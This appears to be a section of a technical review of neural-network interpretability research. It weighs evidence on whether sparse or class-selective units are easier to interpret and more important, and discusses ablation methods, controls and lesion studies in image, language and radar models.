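
Feature absorption shows that pressure towards sparsity can make a feature harder to interpret, although people usually expect sparser units to be easier to interpret. This expectation combines two claims. One is that, within a network, the units with the highest silent rates are the easiest to interpret. The other, which has considerably better evidence, is that training a network to have sparse activations makes its units easier to interpret.

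### Sparser and denser units in the same network

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured interpretability by testing people. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine from the bottom of its range, and picked which of two new images, one from each end of the range, activates the unit more. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5. The study covered 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine image networks, with 30 people judging each unit. With photographs as examples, the average score was about 0.8 in every network.

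The group then compared the scores with two silent rates, measured on the ImageNet validation images: the share of positions in a channel's activation map that are zero after a ReLU, and the share of images for which the whole map is zero. Neither was strongly related to the scores. The group also tested whether units are easier to understand if their activity is concentrated in one part of the image, but correlations between the scores and the local contrast of the activation maps were also weak, ranging from −0.24 to 0.14.

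Noise in the scores probably isn't hiding a strong relation. With 30 answers per unit, the measured score of a unit whose true score is 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.07. In a pilot study, scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 across units, and with that spread the noise would shrink a correlation by only about an eighth. A weak relation could still have gone unnoticed, because with 84 units a correlation has to exceed about 0.21 to be significant at the 5% level.

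The test also provides little information about a unit's ordinary responses, since all the images came from the extremes of its range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it on two networks with new images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and high scores on the easy version did not reliably predict high scores on the harder one. People could also answer correctly by recognising what suppresses a unit, which a silent rate does not measure.

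In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on CLIP, a type of network that matches images with text. They scored each feature's "clarity", which is how similar its 20 most activating images are, as measured by another network. Features that were active on more images tended to have higher clarity. They point out that this contradicts the common assumption that sparsity promotes interpretability. Clarity was more strongly related to the strength of a feature's top activations, with a correlation of 0.75 in one CLIP model.

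The clarity calculation may explain part of the result. Each SAE had 30,000 features, of which 64 could be active on an image, so the average feature is active on about 107 of the 50,000 test images. Clarity covers every response of a feature active on exactly 20 images, including the weakest, but only the strongest 20, or 0.4%, of a feature active on 5,000, and these are more likely to look alike. A fairer comparison would sample the same share of each feature's responses. The features also had a narrow range of sparseness, since the SAE's design makes nearly all of them rarely active. The result therefore doesn't show how they would compare with a unit that responds to half of all images.

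Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, found a much wider range in a network trained to remove noise from ImageNet pictures. They averaged each of the 512 channels in the network's middle block over positions and calculated its participation ratio over about 50,000 images. The channels fell into a common group that responded to most images and a selective group that responded to only a small share. Training used no labels or sparsity penalty.

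The images that most activated four of the selective channels showed periodic lattices, birds on branches, cylindrical objects filling the frame, and dogs' faces. The common channels were harder to interpret. They responded more strongly on average and to a wider range of frequencies and orientations. Kadkhodaie and colleagues take this as a sign that these channels represent general properties such as brightness or the layout of a scene.

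This is the best support among the three studies for the claim that sparser units are easier to interpret, but it rests on only a few sets of top images. The participation ratio defined which channels counted as selective, so it can't also be evidence that they represent features. Class labels might not show whether they do either. When the group clustered images by their channel averages, dogs were grouped by pose and not by breed. A channel for birds on branches would respond to many ImageNet classes, so its class-based selectivity score could be low even if it detected its feature perfectly.

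If a network has two groups of channels, as this one does, comparing the groups might show a difference in interpretability that does not appear within either group. That would be compatible with the weak relations in the other two studies, but nobody has yet had human judges score the denoiser's channels.

### Networks trained to be sparse

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built sparsity into a small five-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. Each layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only its eight largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the average neuron is active on about one token in 1,000.

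They scored 100 random neurons much as Heap and colleagues scored SAE features. A language model (GPT-4o-mini) described each neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used only that description to judge which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. The score is the average accuracy. Ten of the 20 examples did activate the neuron, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Network | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
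|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same prediction loss as the sparse network | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse network | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, eight active neurons per layer | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The comparison at equal width is the most informative because the two networks differ only in the limit on active neurons. Width may help a little, but it can't explain the increase from 0.667 to 0.866. Each network was trained once, from the same random seed, so the intervals include variation from the choice of neurons but not variation between training runs.

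Quite different neurons could have a score of 0.866. When half the examples are active, a description gets this score if it catches 73% of the active examples and never wrongly predicts activity, or if it catches all of them but wrongly predicts activity on 27% of the silent ones. On ordinary text, where only one token in 1,000 activates the neuron, nearly every prediction of activity in the second case would be wrong.

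The choice of examples also favours strong responses, because Korznikov and colleagues sampled active examples in proportion to activation strength. If a neuron has an activation of 9 on ten tokens and 1 on another 90, half the active examples will come from the ten strong tokens, although these are only a tenth of the tokens that activate it. The test also uses only ten silent examples, so it may contain no near misses. A neuron described as responding to loud noises might stay silent for thunder, but the score would reflect this only if thunder were among the ten. The sensitivity test that Tian and colleagues used on SAE features would be a useful addition.

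The limit on active neurons may make neurons learn cleaner features during training, or it may only delete weak activations that don't fit the description. For example, a dense neuron might respond at 5 to words for loud noises and at 0.1 to a wide variety of other words. Setting the weak responses to zero would raise its score even if its weights stayed the same. Korznikov and colleagues raise a similar concern that SoLU, an earlier activation function designed to reduce neurons' average activity, could hide a neuron's extra meanings without removing them. Applying the eight-neuron limit to the dense network after training and scoring its neurons again would show how much of the gain comes from deletion alone.

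A second experiment suggests that more than deletion is involved. The group took one layer of the sparse network and trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce its outputs, reaching a normalised squared error of 0.078. They measured which sparse neurons tended to be active when each dense neuron was. It took about 150 sparse neurons to account for 80% of a typical dense neuron's associations. One dense neuron was linked mainly to four sparse neurons with unrelated roles, such as promoting the names of body parts after "own" and promoting verbs after "they".

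So a sparse layer and a dense layer can compute nearly the same function, even though the sparse layer's neurons are mostly easy to describe and the dense layer's neurons mix many of the sparse ones. But the dense layer also had only an eighth as many neurons, so the mixing could be due to its smaller size as much as to having no limit on activity.

Making a network sparse has drawbacks. According to a formula the group fitted to 35 networks, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the prediction loss the same. Very wide and sparse networks also had more dead neurons. With 16,384 neurons per layer and eight active, 22.9% were dead, compared with 3.5% in the network the group chose to study. The features in that network were simple, as expected from children's stories, so the size of the gain may not carry over to larger models.

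### Few active channels and class-distinct saliency maps

If sparse units are specialised, saliency maps computed from a sparse layer might also be more specific. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) report an apparent example in *CASE*. They tested whether saliency maps for an image classifier change when the target class changes. For each image, they made one map for the most likely class and one for the second most likely, and measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%.

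They tested Grad-CAM, four of its relatives and their own method, CASE. CASE starts from the gradient of the class score with respect to a layer's activations and removes whatever it shares with easily confused classes:

γ⊥ = γ − (γ · γ̄ / ‖γ̄‖²) · γ̄

Here γ is the gradient for the target class and γ̄ is the average gradient for the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. If γ is (2, 1) and γ̄ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 1), so only the part specific to the target class remains. The rest of the method, including the final ReLU, follows Grad-CAM.

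All six methods passed on DenseNet-201, an image network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Results on the other three networks were less consistent, and only CASE passed on all of them. To explain the difference, Williamson and colleagues examined the layer they had used to make the maps, counting a channel as active if its average over positions exceeded 0.001. DenseNet's last convolutional layer had fewer than 20 active channels per class on average, compared with several hundred in the other networks. When they switched to DenseNet's final normalisation layer, where about 1,050 channels were active, only CASE and one other method passed. They conclude that the few channels active in the convolutional layer are highly selective for class.

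The number of active channels is a poor measure of sparsity without the layer's total number of channels. In the standard DenseNet-201, the last convolutional layer has 32 channels and the normalisation layer has 1,920. Nineteen active channels out of 32 would be 59%, and 1,050 out of 1,920 is 55%, so the two layers may be about equally sparse. Neither layer's output has passed through a ReLU, so a channel's average can be negative. If the signs were random, roughly half the channels would count as active.

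The small number of channels could explain why the maps are distinct, even if the units aren't specialised. A weighted sum of 1,920 activation maps tends to highlight the main object whichever class the weights come from, while a sum of 32 depends more on the few channels with large weights. Because the last convolutional layer supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, its maps may also differ between classes and still leave out most of the evidence that the network used.

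Blank maps can also make the test count a missing map as a class-distinct one. If the map for the second class is blank, its "top 5%" of pixels is arbitrary or empty, so its overlap with the other map will probably be low. Williamson and colleagues checked CASE for a related failure, in which removing the shared part leaves almost no gradient, and found no instances among 4,774 maps. But a map with a substantial gradient can still go blank at the final ReLU, so each method's blank rate should be reported with its overlap score.

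In the same study, four of the six methods passed on ConvNeXt, a more recent network with several hundred active channels, so distinct maps do not require few active channels. The study compared existing layers without changing their sparsity, so it can't show that sparsity made the maps more specific. A direct test would train the same network with different limits on the number of active channels and compare maps from the same layer.

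### Sparsity with nothing to learn

Networks can become sparse without learning any feature of their inputs. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with ReLU neurons. At the start of training, about half the neurons in a layer are active on a given token. By the end, an average of 2.7% were active in T5, a language model, although nothing in its training rewarded sparsity. Dead neurons weren't the reason. In T5's first layer, every neuron was active on at least some of the 409,600 tokens tested, although 93.5% of neurons were active on less than 10% of them.

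To find out whether this sparsity comes from structure in the data, Li and colleagues trained an image transformer on three kinds of corrupted data:

- **Random labels.** They kept the photographs but replaced every label with a random one. Fewer than 10% of neurons were active in every layer.
- **Random images.** They replaced each photograph with random pixels. Again, fewer than 10% of neurons were active in every layer.
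- **Endless random data.** They paired random pixels with random labels and never repeated a pair. In the middle layers, between about 10% and 20% of neurons were active.

The random-label experiment is the weakest of these controls because a network can still learn real visual features to memorise each photograph's label. Random images contain no objects or textures, but the network can memorise them individually. Endless random data leaves nothing to learn or memorise, and activity still fell well below the initial 50%. The group didn't measure how interpretable the neurons in these networks were, but a neuron trained only on random pixels can't have learned to detect features such as drusen or dogs.

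A short calculation suggests why activity falls early in training. Let a layer's activations be aⱼ, and let the network's output be the sum of aⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the vector of output weights for neuron j. For a target y and a loss of half the squared error, the derivative with respect to one positive activation is

∂loss/∂aᵢ = aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(vᵢ · vⱼ) − vᵢ · y

At the start of training, the output weights are random, independent of one another and unrelated to the target, so the last two terms average to zero, while the first is always positive. Lowering any positive activation therefore reduces the loss on average, whatever the data. Each active neuron adds random noise to the output, and training begins by reducing that noise. The proof covers only the start of training, since the weights soon come to depend on the targets. In T5, the share of active neurons kept falling for a while and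 then levelled off.

For these transformers, the better baseline for a silent rate is therefore a copy trained for the same number of steps on random inputs and labels. An untrained copy suited the image networks that Zhuang and colleagues studied, but it would be far too lenient here. A neuron silent on 85% of inputs looks unusual compared with an untrained network, where the typical rate is 50%, but ordinary compared with a network trained on random data.

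### Larger networks

Larger transformers tend to be sparser. Li and colleagues found that many middle layers of a 32-layer T5 had less than 1% of their neurons active, while every layer of the shallower versions had more than 1%. Widening a layer also lowered the share of active neurons but raised their number. If sparsity implied specialisation, larger networks should have a larger share of specialised neurons.

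In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for "Rosetta Neurons", which respond similarly in independently trained networks. They ran two networks on the same inputs and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a pair if each was the other's closest match. The study covered language models with up to 30 billion parameters and image models with up to 5 billion.

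The number of Rosetta Neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share falls to about 40% of what it was. Dravid and colleagues also report that Rosetta Neurons become more selective as networks grow, while the growing majority of other neurons remain less selective. In untrained networks, the same procedure found few matches and no clear trend with size.

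One proposed explanation for why neurons with close matches in other networks are more selective is that a network has more useful features to represent than neurons, so the features compete for them. On this account, the features that reduce the loss most get a neuron largely to themselves, and the rest share neurons in combinations that differ from one network to the next. As a network grows, more features get their own neuron, but the number of features that share grows faster. A neuron with a mixture of features specific to its network is unlikely to have a close match elsewhere, so the matching procedure itself would favour selective neurons.

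Together, the two studies suggest that average sparsity and the share of selective neurons can move in opposite directions as networks grow. They used different models and measures, so this is a comparison of trends, not a direct test. Still, a layer's average silent rate seems a poor guide to any one neuron in it. Finding a match for the neuron in a second, independently trained network would be better evidence, because a response that recurs is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

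### Weights can point to a feature that activity does not single out

Researchers rarely know which features a real network ought to learn, so Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) used artificial data in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*. Their inputs had 60 coordinates and fell into 25 clusters. For each cluster, one coordinate showed that an input belonged to it, and another determined the value that the network had to predict. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and gave them no information about the clusters.

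They scored each neuron's weights and activity separately. The weight score is the cosine of the angle between a neuron's weight vector and the plane spanned by one cluster's two coordinates. They called a neuron "specialized" if its weight score was at least 0.9 for some cluster. This is narrower than the meaning of specialisation elsewhere in this report because it doesn't take into account when the neuron responds. The activity score is the share of the neuron's squared activation that comes from a given cluster, assuming all clusters are equally common. A neuron that responds equally to all 25 clusters has an activity score of 0.04.

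| Type of neuron | Weights aligned with one cluster | Of those, more than half of squared activation from that cluster | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7% | 65.7% | 10% |
| GELU | 77.7% | 45.7% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 44.3% | 95.6% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41% |

The percentages leave out neurons that contributed almost nothing to the output. GELU neurons were far more likely than ReLU neurons to have aligned weights, but aligned GELU neurons were less likely than aligned ReLU neurons to respond mainly to their own cluster.

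A hypothetical ReLU neuron for the same data shows how the scores can differ. It has a weight of 0.6 on the coordinate that identifies its cluster, 0.8 on the coordinate used for prediction, and zero on everything else. Its weight score is 1, the maximum. But the prediction coordinate also varies in the other 24 clusters, where it is irrelevant, and high values there activate the neuron. With a bias of zero, the neuron is active on 77% of inputs from its own cluster and half of all other inputs, and only 11% of its squared activation comes from its own cluster.

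Lowering the bias to −2 makes this neuron much sparser without changing its weights. Its silent rate rises from 49% to over 99%, and its own cluster's share of the squared activation rises from 11% to 29%. By that measure it is more selective, but it now responds to only 4% of the inputs in its cluster, so it has become a much worse detector.

ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons can avoid this trade-off because they pass one weighted sum through a nonlinearity and multiply the result by a second weighted sum. One sum can act as a gate that opens only for the right cluster, while the other carries the value needed for the prediction. This may be why 95.6% of the aligned ReGLU neurons responded mainly to their own cluster. The clusters in these experiments were well separated, and Abedsoltan and colleagues knew the relevant directions in advance. In a real network, a researcher would have to estimate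 those directions from labelled inputs before calculating either score.

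## Testing whether the network uses the unit

Saliency maps, silent rates and selectivity scores describe how a unit responds to the input, but whether the network uses the unit depends on how the unit affects the output. Suppose two hidden units each have an activation of 1 on every scan with drusen and 0 on every other scan, and the network's drusen score is three times the first unit's activation plus zero times the second's. Both units detect drusen perfectly, but only the first affects the score.

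In this example, we can tell from the outgoing weights whether the network uses the unit. In a deep network we usually can't, because later layers can block or cancel a unit's effect. Ablation measures that effect directly by altering the unit's activation and running the rest of the network as usual.

### Ablating to zero or to the mean

Replacing a unit's activation a with a constant c changes the pre-activation of each unit k in the next layer by

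Δz_k = w_k · (c − a)

where w_k is the weight from the ablated unit to unit k. The usual choices for c are zero and the unit's mean activation over a set of inputs. Take a ReLU unit with an activation of 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, so that its mean is 0.1. Setting it to zero changes z_k by −10w_k on the active inputs and changes nothing on the others. Setting it to the mean changes z_k by −9.9w_k on the active inputs and by 0.1w_k on the other 99%, so it slightly disturbs inputs that the unit never responded to.

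Zero is the natural replacement value for this unit because the unit is normally at zero. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for every component. If a feature is always on and its activation hardly varies, setting it to zero mostly removes a constant that acts as a bias on later layers, so the resulting damage is little evidence of what the feature tracks. Setting it to its mean removes only the variation.

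Results differ on whether fixing a unit at zero or at its mean does more damage. Morcos and colleagues found that in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), fixing channels at their means hurt accuracy more. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the opposite for transformers, where zeroing attention heads and other whole components was so disruptive that a working submodel had to keep more of them. A likely reason is that a ReLU channel is often near zero anyway, whereas an attention head's output has no such default value. If the two choices lead to different conclusions, both results are worth reporting.

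Resample ablation replaces the unit's activation with its activation on a different input, which guarantees a value that the unit takes in practice. Optimal ablation, from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), replaces it with the constant that increases the model's loss least.

Some researchers zero a unit's incoming weights and bias instead of its activation, which has the same effect for a plain ReLU unit. But if batch normalisation follows the filter, it can turn the zeros into a positive constant, so zeroing the activation after the nonlinearity is safer.

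### Measuring the effect on each group

Ablating a ReLU unit, or setting it to zero, doesn't change the network's output on inputs where the unit is already silent. If a unit is silent on 99% of inputs, ablating it can change at most 1% of the network's predictions. Overall accuracy can therefore fall by at most one percentage point, even if the network depends heavily on the unit for the remaining 1%.

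The effect is even harder to see in overall accuracy when there are many classes. In a test with 365 equally large classes, failing on every image of one class lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.3 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Ablating a channel in the last convolutional layer that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Those two classes account for about half of the overall drop.

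The loss should therefore be measured separately for the group that the unit supposedly detects and for the other groups, which may even improve. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) describes zeroing 26 neurons in an audio network that were specific to classical music and jazz. This affected particular genres more clearly than zeroing random neurons did, and accuracy on country and pop went up, probably because the network had mistaken some of those recordings for classical music or jazz. Such a gain is part of the unit's effect, but it cancels some of the loss in an overall average.

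### Controls and redundancy

Removing almost anything from a network does some damage, so the effect of ablating the unit needs to be compared with the effect of ablating others. These should come from the same layer, because layers differ in how sensitive they are to ablation. They should also have similar activity, because zeroing a rarely or weakly active unit changes less. One way to match units is by how much ablating them changes the next layer. For a ReLU unit set to zero, the size of this change is its activation times the length of its outgoing weight vector.

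Dravid and colleagues tested Rosetta Neurons, which have close counterparts in other networks, by zeroing 2,672 of them among the 36,864 neurons in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of other neurons, distributed across the layers in the same way. Removing the Rosetta Neurons made the model's predictions much worse. The random sets were not matched for activity, so some of the difference could come from Rosetta Neurons being more active.

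A neuron with high average activity or impact isn't necessarily important for a particular task. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) scored each neuron's impact on examples from a language benchmark and on random text. Deactivating the 28 neurons whose scores differed most between the two, about 0.006% of the model, lowered performance by 17.8%. Deactivating 28 random neurons, or the 28 with the highest average impact, had almost no effect.

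Single-unit ablation can also miss a unit's role if other units duplicate it. Suppose units u₁ and u₂ both have an activation of 1 on drusen scans, and a later unit computes min(1, u₁ + u₂). Removing either one leaves the later unit at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The two single effects add up to zero, although the pair produces the whole response. For this reason, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked units by some score and removed increasingly large sets of them in that order. They cite an earlier study in which removing two neurons together often did more damage than the total from removing each alone.

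Zhou and colleagues also removed units in sets. For each class, they repeatedly searched for the next unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy on that class. Removing five units found this way lowered a class's accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. Measuring these drops on the images used in the search overstates them, but probably not by enough to explain the difference from random units.

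### The dispute over selective units

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues challenged the idea that the most easily interpreted units are the most important. They ablated units one at a time in three image classifiers and compared the rise in test loss with each unit's class selectivity index. For a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted how much a unit mattered. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet showed no sign that selective channels mattered more. Replacing the index with mutual information gave similar results.

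Depth explains part of this. Units in early layers were less selective than those in late layers, and ablating them did more damage. Pooling the layers therefore produces a negative correlation between selectivity and damage even if selectivity has no effect within any layer. Amjad and colleagues found a similar pattern in small fully connected networks. When they ranked units across the whole network, removing those with the least information about the class did more damage than removing random ones. But units with more class information or selectivity tended to be more important when each layer was ranked separately, at least in ReLU networks.

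Depth can't explain everything, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately for each layer of the convolutional networks, and in the CIFAR-10 network it was negative in early layers and about zero in later ones. The two groups used different architectures, and removing units in sets can reveal effects that redundancy masks when units are removed one at a time.

Zhou and colleagues accepted that ablating one unit hardly affects overall accuracy, but argued that the damage to individual classes matters more. In their place-recognition AlexNet, ablating any single unit in the three layers they show lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. In the last convolutional layer, though, ablating any one of more than half the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over ten points, and ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall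 class by 50 points. Ablating units with higher class selectivity tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class.

The maximum accuracy drop over 365 classes is partly due to chance. With 200 test images per class, if an ablation switched 4% of answers between right and wrong at random, the worst class would typically lose about four percentage points. That is far less than the losses for youth hostels or waterfalls. Zhou and colleagues also compared single units with random directions, which mix all the units in a layer. They rotated the layer's activations at random, set one coordinate to zero and rotated them back. Removing a random direction usually caused a smaller maximum drop than removing a unit, although both were equally likely to produce a large drop by chance.

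Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, replied that the relation between selectivity and the maximum class drop was real but weak. The correlation had a magnitude of about 0.22, so selectivity explained only about 5% of the variation in the maximum drop. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

Removing a selective unit doesn't always do the most damage to its preferred class. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the most damaged class from a unit's selectivity for each class. In networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for only 38% of units, though this is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

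Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) found in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* that removing some selective units could improve a network. They deleted, one at a time, the 4,096 units in each of two fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-19, and measured the loss on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In AlexNet's fc6 layer, deleting one highly selective unit lowered the loss by 0.05%, while deleting a less selective one raised it by 0.29%. Across fc6, the rise in loss had a correlation of −0.43 with selectivity and −0.51 with lifetime sparseness. Both correlations were close to zero in the next layer, fc7.

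Some negative correlation is expected, because sparse units are inactive on most images and deleting them changes nothing there. But inactivity alone can't explain why deleting some units lowers the loss. Kanda and colleagues examined 597 fc6 units with above-median selectivity whose deletion lowered the loss. Deleting such a unit typically raised the loss on its preferred category and lowered it on the others.

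The fall in the other categories follows almost automatically from how the group chose the units, since those categories make up 999 of the 1,000. The rise in the preferred category is more informative because that way of choosing favours a fall. The rise suggests that these units helped with their own category and interfered slightly with the rest.

The improvements were also tiny, and were measured in loss, not accuracy. The test set contained only the five images per category that the networks recognised best, so a lower loss may just mean more confidence in answers that were already correct. When Kanda and colleagues deleted many units at once, accuracy was highest if the remaining units were a mixture of selective and less selective ones, rather than all of one kind.

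The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. A unit's class selectivity is a poor predictor of its effect on overall performance and a weak predictor of its largest effect on any one class. Some selective units still matter a great deal to particular classes, and the only way to find out which ones is to ablate them.

### Training networks with more or less selectivity

Ablation removes a unit from a network whose other weights developed with that unit in place. It can show whether this network uses the unit, but not whether a network needs selective units to perform well. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos addressed the second question by changing the training objective:

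loss = classification loss − α · (average class selectivity index)

They averaged the index over the channels in each layer, then over all layers except the output layer. A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

| Network and dataset | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | +2 points |
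| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | About −1 point |

Rewarding selectivity reduced ResNet18's accuracy, which fell significantly at the smallest positive α and dropped from about 52% to about 25% at α = 5. Most units were still active on at least 80% of inputs at a setting where accuracy had already fallen, so the loss was not caused by units becoming almost always silent, which is one way a network could raise its selectivity index.

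A network might also keep its selectivity despite the penalty by moving it from single units into combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sums of channels with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in general. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so selectivity there may have survived in combinations.

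These experiments show that image classifiers can work well with little class selectivity in their units. An ordinary network may still use its selective units, since a network trained without them can learn to do the same task in another way. The penalty also applies only to class selectivity, so it would do little to prevent a unit from detecting something many classes share, such as fur.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* examines why networks learn selective units if they can do without them, following ResNet-50 networks through 90 passes over ImageNet. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass and then fell over the next few. Removing the most selective channels did more damage in this early period than later, although one of the three blocks of layers showed the pattern less clearly. Removing random channels did about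 the same damage throughout training.

Even early in training, however, removing random channels from these layers did more damage than removing selective ones. "Selective units matter most early" therefore means that they matter more early in training than later, not that they matter more than other units. But in the last block, removing selective channels did more damage than removing random ones at every stage.

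The study also penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, with a strong penalty of α = −20. Applying it from the start lowered accuracy for the rest of training, but starting it after the first pass or later had little effect. A weaker penalty of α = −1 made little difference even when applied from the start, so the harm depended on both timing and strength. It is less certain that the network needed selective units, because a penalty as strong as α = −20 may dominate the objective while the network is still learning its first useful features.

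### A lesion study with separate selection and test images

Larger sets of units with a shared preference can have a much clearer role than single units. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle ablated such sets in an AlexNet that had learned from ImageNet photographs without labels. They used a separate collection of greyscale pictures to choose the units. A "face unit" had to respond significantly more to faces than to bodies, scenes, objects, words and scrambled images. They chose body, scene and word units in the same way. They then trained a simple readout to classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and its top five guesses included the right answer 61.5% of the time.

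Next, they set every face unit in the network's seven ReLU layers to zero and retested the network on the categories without retraining it. They used half of the test images to find the ten categories whose accuracy fell most and the other half to measure the drop. Accuracy on those ten fell by 53.2 points. When they removed the scene units instead, accuracy on the same ten rose by 2.4 points, so the drop was specific to the face units.

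ImageNet has no face category. Several of the categories whose recognition worsened most were dog breeds, and others, such as "seat belt" and "cradle", often have people in their images. The units therefore help the network recognise more than human faces. The original comparison could not show this because "face" was only one of a few options.

Categories that activated a set of units more strongly before the lesion tended to lose more accuracy after it, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and the change in accuracy. Lesioning random sets with the same number of units in each layer did not produce this pattern. The relation is partly arithmetic, because zeroing units removes more activity for the categories that activate them most, while a random set responds similarly to most categories. The result still shows that the network used this activity for recognition, but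 not that each unit in a set was necessary. The sets were also large, with 35.7% of fc6 units selective for one of the four categories.

### Units that respond to noise and units that restore an image

Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, found a case where the units with the clearest response were poor targets for an intervention. They studied SARMAE, a network that reconstructs radar images from a few visible patches. Radar images contain speckle, a grainy noise that multiplies the brightness of each point by a random amount. They used artificial scenes so that they could run the network on both a clean image and a speckled version of it.

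They identified 38 neurons that responded selectively to speckle, of which 36 remained selective when most of the image was hidden. Instead of ablating these neurons, they restored them, replacing each one's activation on the noisy image with its activation on the clean one. They measured the share of the lost reconstruction quality that came back:

recovery = (restored score − noisy score) / (clean score − noisy score)

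The score is the correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene. Restoring the 36 neurons gave a recovery of −2.5%, so it made the reconstruction slightly worse.

The researchers also chose 64 neurons in the first encoder layer by their estimated effect on the score. They estimated each neuron's effect by multiplying the difference between its clean and noisy activations by the gradient of the score. On new scenes, restoring these neurons' clean activations gave a recovery of 44.1%, compared with 0.2% to 5.1% for random sets of the same size in a similar test. Clean activations from a different scene made the reconstruction worse, even when the researchers matched the size of the change, so the 64 neurons carried information about the particular scene.

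None of the 36 speckle-selective neurons was among the 64, but this is weak evidence that a neuron's response is unrelated to whether the network uses it. Only three of the 36 were in the first encoder layer, which has 3,072 neurons, and a random choice of 64 neurons from that layer would miss all three about 94% of the time. A follow-up in deeper layers is more informative because it compared equal numbers of neurons chosen by estimated effect and by selectivity. Recovery was 18.8% for those chosen by estimated effect and −3.1% for those chosen by selectivity.

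Singh and Krishna then restored the 64 neurons while holding the 36 speckle-selective neurons at their noisy values, and 96.5% of the improvement remained. So most of the improvement did not require the speckle-selective neurons to change. The method can detect such a dependence, because holding part of three attention heads in the decoder removed 37% of the improvement.

The network may still use those neurons. Holding a neuron at its noisy value keeps its contribution, whereas ablation would remove it. The neurons might, for example, help later layers discount the noise. Resetting them to their clean values on a noisy image would then remove a useful signal, which would fit the slight loss in quality. Ablating them on speckled images and measuring reconstruction quality would test this.

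Whether a unit is used also depends on the task. Singh and Krishna gave the same network's features to a land cover classifier. Restoring the 64 neurons did not clearly improve the classifier's performance, but restoring the entire first layer did.
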